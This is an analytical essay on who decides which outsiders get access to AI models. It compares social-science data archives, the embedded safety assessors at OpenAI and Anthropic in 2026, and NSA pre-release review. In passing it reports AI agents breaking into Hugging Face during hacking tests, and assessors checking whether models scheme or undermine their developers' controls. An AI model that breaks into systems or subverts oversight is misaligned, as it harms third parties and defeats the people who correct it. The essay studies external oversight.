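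The five controls work together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. SecureLab can offer very detailed records because it tightly controls people, settings and outputs, while open data need almost no checks on users because the files are harmless. An AI broker could similarly give vetted teams deeper access on secure servers. However, the framework gives little guidance on who should decide how to apply the controls, and a developer could apply all five in its own interest.

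The archives keep output checks away from the people a study might embarrass. SecureLab's checkers look for disclosure, not at the conclusions, and they don't work for the department whose policy the study may criticise. According to the UK Data Service's *Annual Report 2024–25*, staff processed 145 releases in the second half of the year, taking two days on average when the outputs were clean. Getting access takes much longer. The average wait for sensitive data fell by 64% over the year, but the waits the service charted ranged from 14 to 131 days, depending on the type of data and the year.

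ICPSR's virtual enclave, its equivalent of SecureLab, blocks internet access and prevents copying. Both the lead researcher and the researcher's institution must sign an agreement. Between July 2024 and March 2025, ICPSR carried out 439 disclosure reviews and sent 164 packages of restricted data to 81 institutions, according to its *Council Minutes* (2025). An AI broker with a few hundred projects a year would therefore operate on a similar scale, but judging whether a finding about a model would help an attacker is harder than checking a table for small numbers.

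### Funding pressure in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Institute of Museum and Library Services had terminated grants to ICPSR. ICPSR had more than 160 funded projects, so it could lose several without a crisis. It still expected a surplus of about $1.6 million that year and budgeted for a surplus of $450,000 the next year. In June 2025, NSF also began a $1.75 million award to move ICPSR's collections to a modern platform, according to NSF's *Leveraging the Research Data Ecosystem for ICPSR's Comprehensive Data Archive*.

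Membership also held up, at 824 institutions, but ICPSR expected to collect only about $4.9 million in dues in the 2026 financial year, against a goal of $5.15 million. Sweden had decided to end its national membership because of budget cuts, and some large American universities were negotiating over theirs. Universities that lose federal grants have less to spend on dues, so ICPSR's two main sources of income can shrink together. The council raised dues by 3% for the 2027 financial year, and the director, Margaret Levenstein, suggested building the reserves up to about $15 million, half a year's spending.

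Levenstein also told the council that federal funding was leading to self-censorship and narrower research agendas, and worried that surveys were losing their questions on gender identity and sexuality. ICPSR was taking legal advice on a US rule that restricts sharing bulk data with users in six countries, including China and Russia. Such a rule lets a government restrict who can use an archive without changing the archive's budget.

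Even so, ICPSR risked displeasing its federal funders by downloading more than 1,500 government datasets that its staff feared agencies would delete, and by opening DataLumos, its public repository for such data, to outside volunteers. The volunteers had added more than 4,000 datasets by mid-2026, according to the Data Rescue Project's *Thank you Maggie Levenstein, outgoing ICPSR Director*. The work also brought ICPSR more individual donations in six months than ever before. An elected council and a reserve probably made this risk easier to take, but we can't tell from this episode how ICPSR would have acted if most of its grants had been at stake.

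The UK Data Service was in a more stable position. Its six-year award had just begun, and the number of people using its data rose by about 10% in the year to March 2025. The uncertainty comes from the ESRC's review of all its data services, which began with £3 million for nine pilot projects. According to UKRI's *Future data services sandpit*, the ESRC invited researchers in 2026 to compete for five to ten larger projects worth up to £21.6 million in total, of which it will pay 80%. That total is more than half the value of the service's award. The service may benefit from the new systems, or other institutions may build systems that do part of its job. The ESRC will decide, whereas ICPSR's members would have a vote on who ran such a change.

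### Vetting researchers for Meta

ICPSR has also tried brokering access to data that Meta holds. The Meta Content Library is a searchable database of public posts from Facebook, Instagram and now Threads, which Meta keeps on its own systems and updates continually. When the library opened to researchers in November 2023, ICPSR announced that every application would go through its staff. ICPSR also provided an enclave where approved researchers could analyse the data with code, and it checked what they took out. Meta ran the ordinary search page.

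This separated selection from ownership more clearly than Social Science One had. ICPSR had permanent staff, a published procedure and no stake in what the research found. Reviews took four to six weeks, and ICPSR then told Meta and the applicant whether the application had succeeded. In a presentation to researchers, Meta promised not to restrict topics or review publications. Meta also benefited from ICPSR's reputation. In a letter posted on US senator Chris Coons's website, it cited ICPSR's role as support for a "fair and independent application process".

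ICPSR could decide only which researchers used the Meta Content Library, while Meta decided what it contained and how long it would stay available. Vetting researchers carefully does not reveal omissions, such as the data on half of American users that Facebook left out of the URLs dataset.

Meta could also replace the organization that reviewed applications. It first added its own secure computing environment as an alternative to ICPSR's enclave. Then, on December 8, 2025, Meta (2025) announced that CASD, a French centre for secure data access, would review applications instead of ICPSR, and that researchers would apply through Meta's own website. Meta thanked ICPSR's team and gave no reason for the change. CASD is experienced and reputable, and nothing suggests that Meta was punishing ICPSR for a decision. But future reviewers will know that Meta didn't need a reason to replace ICPSR.

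The new procedure gives Meta a larger role. CASD's review typically takes two to three weeks. Meta then processes the application, which can take another two to three weeks, and tells the applicant the outcome. The published guide does not list the grounds on which Meta could refuse someone CASD had approved, and a rejected applicant may be unable to tell which of the two made the decision.

Meta's computers are now also cheaper to use. ICPSR's enclave was free to these researchers until the end of 2025. From March 2026, SOMAR, ICPSR's social media archive, charges a new team $1,000 to start and $371 a month, or $5,452 for the first full year. Meta's environment is free, but according to Meta's *Secure computing platforms*, Meta wipes outputs and local files from researchers' notebooks there every month, except for approved work on systemic risks in the EU. ICPSR's charges are reasonable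 because they pay for servers and staff, but they mean that researchers must pay to work somewhere Meta does not run.

ICPSR kept control of access where it held a copy of the data. Meta deposited data from the 2020 election study with ICPSR, and researchers still apply there for access. Meta's *Get access* still named ICPSR as the reviewer for another Meta resource about how advertisers target users. But it also announced a pause in applications from December 19, 2025, which left ICPSR with none to review.

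### Deposited copies and live models

An archive's costs come mostly from acquiring, cleaning and preserving data. The UK Data Service recorded about 141,000 downloads in the year to March 2025, or roughly £44 of its annual award per download, but each additional download costs it almost nothing. Every experiment on a frontier model, however, uses expensive computing, so a broker would run out of money faster as more researchers used it. ICPSR's members together pay less than $5 million a year in dues. That amount could support a council, a vetting staff and a modest reserve, but would leave little for large experiments.

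A model's commercial value makes its owner more cautious about depositing it but doesn't rule out a deposit. In June 2025 ICPSR was completing a multi-year agreement with Zillow, an American property company, to manage a large collection of property tax data on the University of Michigan's servers. A frontier model is far more valuable than this data, and anyone who copied the weights would have the whole product. ICPSR's systems meet a federal security standard suited to confidential records, but a developer would probably demand much stronger security before handing over its weights.

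A depositor can't easily take back data that an archive holds, whereas a developer can withdraw a live model at any time. Datasets in DataLumos, for example, stay available even if the agencies that made them have closed the original pages. Deposit also lets a second team return to the same file years later and check the first team's work.

Archives also do not rely wholly on goodwill for their material. Public funders such as the ESRC and the US National Institutes of Health expect grant recipients to share their data, and many do so by depositing it with an archive. AI developers pay for their own models and have no comparable obligation. In place of that obligation, an AI broker would need a law or a long contract that guaranteed a minimum period of access and prevented the developer from choosing the reviewer.

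Part of the archives' approach might still apply directly to AI models. Developers could give a sufficiently secure broker the models they have withdrawn from sale, which would have lost much of their commercial value. Researchers could then study the models' internals and repeat one another's experiments without asking the developer each time. They would still need the developer's permission to study its newest models.

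## OpenAI and Anthropic choosing their own outside assessors

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let embedded assessors work inside their offices. These are outsiders who work within a developer and can use its internal systems or talk to its staff. They had access to models and records that neither company would deposit in an archive. Their job was to check safety claims, so they had less freedom than a university team with its own research question. Each company chose its own assessors. Someone also had to decide what the assessors could see and agree what they could publish.

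### From promises to agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic promised access to outside evaluators after AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. On September 12, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the idea within days.

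Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models work against their developers, explained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where it runs a model.

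On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted each company to host several independent evaluators, give them the access that senior risk staff have, and protect them from retaliation. Four days later, OpenAI published its own list of four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

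On September 29, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord with four parts: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the accord as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

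Anthropic acted first, announcing employee-like access for a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because banks cannot choose or dismiss their examiners.

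OpenAI's four agreements followed on November 16. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developer's controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

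On December 3 the accord's signatories agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and the minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31. Some auditors may therefore start work before there are any standards to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

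### OpenAI's terms and the Forum's conditions

| | The Forum's minimum | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Several independent organisations per company | Four organisations, chosen by OpenAI |
| Scope | Access equal to that of senior staff doing similar work | Selected models, records and employees |
| Duration | None stated | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Payment | Nothing that depends on findings; funding that survives bad news | Transluce unpaid, with computing costs covered |
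| Publication | Full editorial control; findings and evidence released | Assessors write their own reports, with limits on what they can include |
| Redaction | Time-limited, for a short list of critical interests | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information |
| Termination | Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits | Not covered in Transluce's published terms |

The Forum asked companies to avoid evaluators that a developer owns or governs, or that do other significant business with it, but did not ask them to stop choosing their own assessors. OpenAI chose Transluce and must also approve each Transluce employee who comes in. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can screen these people for conflicts of interest as well as for security, so it has a say in whether its own assessors are independent enough.

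The widest gap is in scope. Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. Transluce said this is not comparable to the access employees have. It can ask for more, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run OpenAI has selected. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

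The Forum's conditions do not include duration, although it affects how much an assessor can find. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days after the letter, recommended continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. Transluce's six weeks start in early December, so they include Christmas and New Year.

Transluce is stricter about payment than the Forum requires. It takes no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI supplies computing, devices and a temporary workspace. The Forum objects only to payment that depends on the findings, which OpenAI had already ruled out in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The same paper says that OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and that some decline. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but Transluce then needs another funder. METR similarly relies mostly on donors.

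Transluce controls the text of its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Yet studying how unreleased models behave is one of the main reasons to embed an outside team. If the team found a dangerous tendency in an internal model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report, but it could not tell the public.

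Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing office gossip as findings, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of awkward information. Apollo may then report that the company declined to confirm it.

The Forum would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact any other non-public information, which could cover almost everything the team learns on site. Apollo's terms are better, because OpenAI cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo can both explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. This is progress since 2025, when the contract excerpts OpenAI published required its written approval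 before publication and treated the contract's terms as confidential.

Protection against termination may matter less than it seems. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. OpenAI could respond to an unwelcome report by letting talks about that assessment lapse, and Transluce would struggle to prove retaliation.

### What OpenAI stated and what critics inferred

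OpenAI's own claims are fairly modest. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes from *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. The quoted passages present the agreements as meeting OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord and do not mention Altman's promise. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that the company expected to deepen these relationships. OpenAI also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance.

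Critics inferred that OpenAI was retreating. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired by October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Korbak knew this work well because he had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, but he may also have a grievance over his firing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Mowshowitz also suspected a retreat, but he welcomed the pilots and accepted that they might satisfy the accord.

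Like these critics, OpenAI's chosen assessors describe a difference between its promise and its terms. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's motive is harder to establish, because a company would begin with narrow pilots whether it was backing out of a promise or cautiously trying something new. The terms OpenAI offers in 2027 will be better evidence of its motive.

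### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Anthropic had already accepted public criticism from METR. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report in which the company rated the risk of catastrophe from models automating research as very low. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

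METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a harder test of this openness. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

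On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's review may have influenced that decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

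Anthropic's commercial and safety reasons for the redactions are hard to separate, because details of how it speeds up research would help its competitors commercially and might also help the whole industry build dangerous models sooner. The Forum's conditions would permit redactions for intellectual property and for public safety, so Anthropic's redactions might comply, but limiting the permitted reasons does not limit how much a company can remove.

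The redactions are a considerable loss to readers because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. A second team might reasonably reach a different view, but none can see the material. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, had argued in October that evaluators need repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

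Anthropic also seems to have had wider redaction rights in the November assessment than it had announced for the embedded team. Сизов reported that in October the company gave up any veto over publication and limited redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. In the November assessment, it could redact any non-public information. METR may have done that work under an earlier agreement, in which case its next reports should contain more evidence.

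### Ties between assessors and developers

Most of the assessors already had some connection to the industry. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several studies on which Apollo had collaborated with OpenAI, including one that tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. Apollo must now judge whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert controls. Its earlier work with OpenAI on a similar question makes it more competent to do this but less of an outsider.

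Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. OpenAI named its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, which led Mowshowitz to compare the arrangement to contract work. Refusing such a large offer suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that a developer might one day buy has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

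In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced its largest commitment, under which it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's standard, set out in October, is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits when customers trust the models it evaluates.

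The usual reply is that the pool of experts is small. The events of 2026 partly support this. METR is assessing both OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR and Apollo had already published assessments of OpenAI's models by 2025. But companies can make the pool look smaller than it is by repeatedly inviting groups they know. Other groups also test models, including FAR.AI, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, whose heads signed the Forum's letter.

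OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, the usual safeguards when experts have worked for a developer. But a shortage of experts does little to excuse business ties between an assessor and the company it assesses, because the organisations hold those ties, not the few people with the right skills.

### What academics get

University researchers get far less access than embedded assessors. OpenAI and Anthropic have given academics API credits and chosen the recipients themselves. This practice was already familiar when Harrington and Vermeulen surveyed developers' programmes in 2024. Credits make experiments cheaper but normally cover only black-box access, which a researcher with a good grant could pay for anyway.

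Some outside experts get deeper access, but for the company's purposes. OpenAI invited specialists to test its ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 models with biological scenarios they devised themselves, using versions that would answer even harmful requests. The specialists then scored how much the model could help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. OpenAI chose the specialists, set the question, and used the scores in its own deployment decisions.

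Neither arrangement would suit the imagined university team that wanted to record a model's activations for several months. API credits would not let the team see inside the model. An embedded place would, but those go to organisations that examine something the developer has agreed to open up. These places are also scarce, since METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI total twelve people. The Forum's signatories asked companies not to treat embedding as a replacement for giving independent researchers broader access, but none of the deadlines agreed in December concerns academic research.

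### Should developers decide?

Developers have serious reasons to want control. Someone with an employee's access could leak or steal a product worth billions, and the developer would bear much of the loss. METR's work at both companies also exposes two competitors' secrets to the same organisation, so each company has reason to check who comes in and what they publish. On-site work can reduce these risks, and GovAI expects embedding to allow deeper assessment under stronger security controls.

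Developers also understand their systems better than any outsider does. OpenAI studied how dangerous its gpt-oss models could become after malicious fine-tuning. It judged that outside groups generally lacked the infrastructure and expertise to repeat the experiments, so it asked them to review its methods instead and changed its procedure in response. An independent body without that knowledge might have paid for a replication that outside groups could not carry out.

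Speed may be the best argument for letting companies choose their own assessors. Anthropic announced METR's access about a month after making its promise, and OpenAI signed agreements nine weeks after Altman made his. Social Science One, by comparison, waited twenty months for its main dataset.

METR's two arrangements make the security argument look weaker. METR has broad access to internal tools and staff at Anthropic, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run. Both companies are protecting similar secrets from the same non-profit, so a general need for security cannot explain the difference. OpenAI might have particular weaknesses that justify more caution, but it has not published such a reason.

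OpenAI has moved partway towards letting someone else rule on trade-secret redactions. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of OpenAI's managers but belongs to the foundation's board. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction by Anthropic is justified, but nobody has to act on its opinion.

The developer's technical knowledge is a reason to consult it about what is feasible, but Apollo's pilot shows how consultation can turn into control over the research question. Apollo set out to study training, testing and internal use, but according to Meinke, OpenAI reduced the work to a small part of that. Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may now be unable to reach a definite answer. An inconclusive report would do OpenAI little harm, but a university team that got the same result would have wasted months.

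METR's reviews are the best evidence in favour of developer control because they show that an assessor can criticise the company that chose it and still be invited back. But Anthropic allowed this voluntarily, and OpenAI offered narrower terms after signing the same accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have until the end of December to hire their own auditors.

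## US security agencies and early access to frontier models

In the United States, developers no longer decide alone which outsiders get their newest models first. In June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic spying, a leading role in deciding which models the government should examine before release. By July, officials were reportedly also approving the companies that got early access, as a broker would. The government uses its access to assess the models, and the companies use theirs mainly to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers do, so neither is doing open-ended research.

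### The text of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2. Section 3 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a review process. They had to develop a classified benchmark to test models' hacking ability and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term in any other way.

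The NSA's director makes this determination. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House, and several other officials, but does not need their agreement. Read strictly, the sentence gives the director power only over the threshold, but most commentators think it also covers the decision on each model. Mingyan Liu argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that, on this broader reading, the same official sets the standard and judges models by it, and nobody outside can catch a mistake.

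A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The public may wait longer, because the order doesn't limit how long partners can have a model before the public does.

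The order also says that section 3 does not authorize compulsory licensing. Companies can decline to hand over a model, but the NSA can apply the label without their consent. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), pointed out that developers can neither see nor contest the test the NSA uses. The ban on licensing applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws.

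The order's standard closing clauses require agencies to carry it out with whatever appropriations they have, so it brings no new money for the reviews or for outside researchers. The clauses also prevent the order from creating any right that can be enforced against the government, so an organisation, such as a broker, that officials turn down as a trusted partner can't use the order to challenge the decision in court.

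### From voluntary review to approved lists

The White House had begun to influence access before the order. In the spring, it opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to its Mythos model to about 70 companies. Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials cited limited computing capacity as well as security.

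Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other legal powers. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the government's records, gives the dates. On June 12 the department issued a directive under export-control law, and Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within ninety minutes. The government had never before used this power to control access to an AI model. Two weeks later it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

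The administration treated OpenAI similarly but less harshly, asking it to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The company gave early access only to partners the government had vetted. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

On July 14 the White House launched Gold Eagle, the software vulnerability clearinghouse that the order had called for. Companies and agencies report flaws to it, and it coordinates checking and patching them. The Treasury hosts it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026)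 describes Gold Eagle's work in general terms and does not cover who may use which model.

Three days later CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that Gold Eagle would also have a role in approving early access to models. Until then, Anthropic had picked the members of Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. Both companies would now need explicit government approval for their partner lists, according to The Next Web's summary of the CNBC report, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official denied this, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

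The order itself has the government help select partners, so these accounts differ only on who makes the final decision. A company may formally make that decision and still feel unable to refuse the government, especially a month after the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Quartz notes that OpenAI accepted a government-vetted list only after officials had pressed it to delay GPT-5.6. This supports what CNBC's sources said about what happened in practice, but not necessarily what they said about Gold Eagle's role.

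"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry event, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Kosiba would not name the companies involved or say whether any had supplied an unreleased system. "Access" could range from using a model on the company's servers to running a copy inside a government network. The White House had told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download.

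By December the NSA's role seemed larger than officials had admitted. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delayed them. It also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. The report names neither the models nor its sources, but it is consistent with the events of June. Trump has since chosen Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose office oversees the NSA, to lead the federal "Super Intelligence Task Force". The task force also agreed on the audit deadlines in the White House accord, so Clayton is now involved in both government review and private assessment.

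| Decision | Under the order | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the government covers | NSA director, using a classified benchmark | Benchmark and results secret |
| Whether to submit a model | The developer | Companies took part, some under pressure |
| Who gets early access | The developer and the government together | Government approval needed, according to CNBC's sources |
| Whether to release a model | The developer | Commerce Department stopped two models in June; officials later rejected or pulled back others |

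### Trusted partners and the records lawsuit

The government has not published the names of the trusted partners, the criteria for choosing them, or a way to apply. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the most sought-after prizes in corporate America, and one that few outside the administration understand. The order gives only the purpose of early access, which is to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. In the order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. Universities are not on that list, and nothing public shows whether one could become a trusted partner.

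On August 7, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, but not for the classified benchmark. The agencies produced nothing, and the group sued them on September 1. In its complaint, it notes that the government has not said which statute authorises either the framework or Gold Eagle.

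The first release, about two weeks later, ran to 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out almost all of it. It showed little except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

In September Protect Democracy agreed to narrow its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that on October 30 the administration still declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. It lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.

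The government cited three exemptions for that document, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged discussions inside government. The first is hard to reconcile with a White House official's statement to reporters on August 3 that the framework was unclassified but that the administration did not intend to broadcast it. Perhaps the final text has classified passages, or officials classified it later. The exemption for internal discussions also looks weak for a document that companies have read. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington on August 4 to review the framework. They may have seen a different draft.

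### The case for security control

Encryption provides the best argument for putting a security agency in charge. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's civilian testing body, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break codes. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because China might steal it, but it is unclear whether all of them paused. In December the NSA published a warning and guidance on replacing vulnerable encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet,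 though not in the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

An ordinary research broker would have handled this badly. Its scientific board might have approved a proposal on the same mathematics without knowing how close the models were. Because brokers usually promise free publication, attackers could then have learned where to look from the published results before anyone had fixed the problem. The NSA has staff who know which codes protect which systems and already work with secrets. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the best models and handle an encryption emergency.

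Misuse is also a risk in more ordinary hacking. Anthropic held back the first version of Mythos because the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. According to Defense One, the NSA has used Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks. An agency that watches foreign hackers can also tell which of a model's abilities would add to what those hackers can already do, but it often can't explain its reasoning without revealing how it got its information.

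Politicians of both parties accept much of this. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, told a conference in May that it "would be insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, 2026). But the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should run the tests, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). In the article's assessment, the administration preferred the spy agencies.

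The argument supports security testing much more strongly than it supports control over who gets a model. The NSA can warn that a model is dangerous, or that an applicant's computers are insecure, without deciding who gets access. Liu's proposal would divide the work this way, with federally funded research centres as outside assessors and the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishing criteria for trusted partners. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

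The NSA also has its own interest in the outcome. Officials told The New York Times that the agency was using Mythos to evaluate how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Defense One. A software flaw is useful to a spy agency only until somebody repairs it, so the NSA, which classifies models, benefits in some cases if fewer outsiders have tools for finding flaws. Nothing public suggests the NSA has held back a model for this reason, but a broker's governors should not have such a conflict of interest.

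### Costs for outside research

Some secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train models to do well or badly on it, and foreign agencies would learn which abilities worry the United States. Those reasons don't justify keeping the rules for choosing partners secret. Data archives also guard sensitive material, but they publish the steps an applicant must complete.

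Secrecy has also spread to CAISI, a civilian body. In June The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reined in CAISI. In a letter published later that month, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because open findings help later researchers. CAISI's published work had included security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Classifying such evaluations prevents scientists without clearance from reusing or disputing them.

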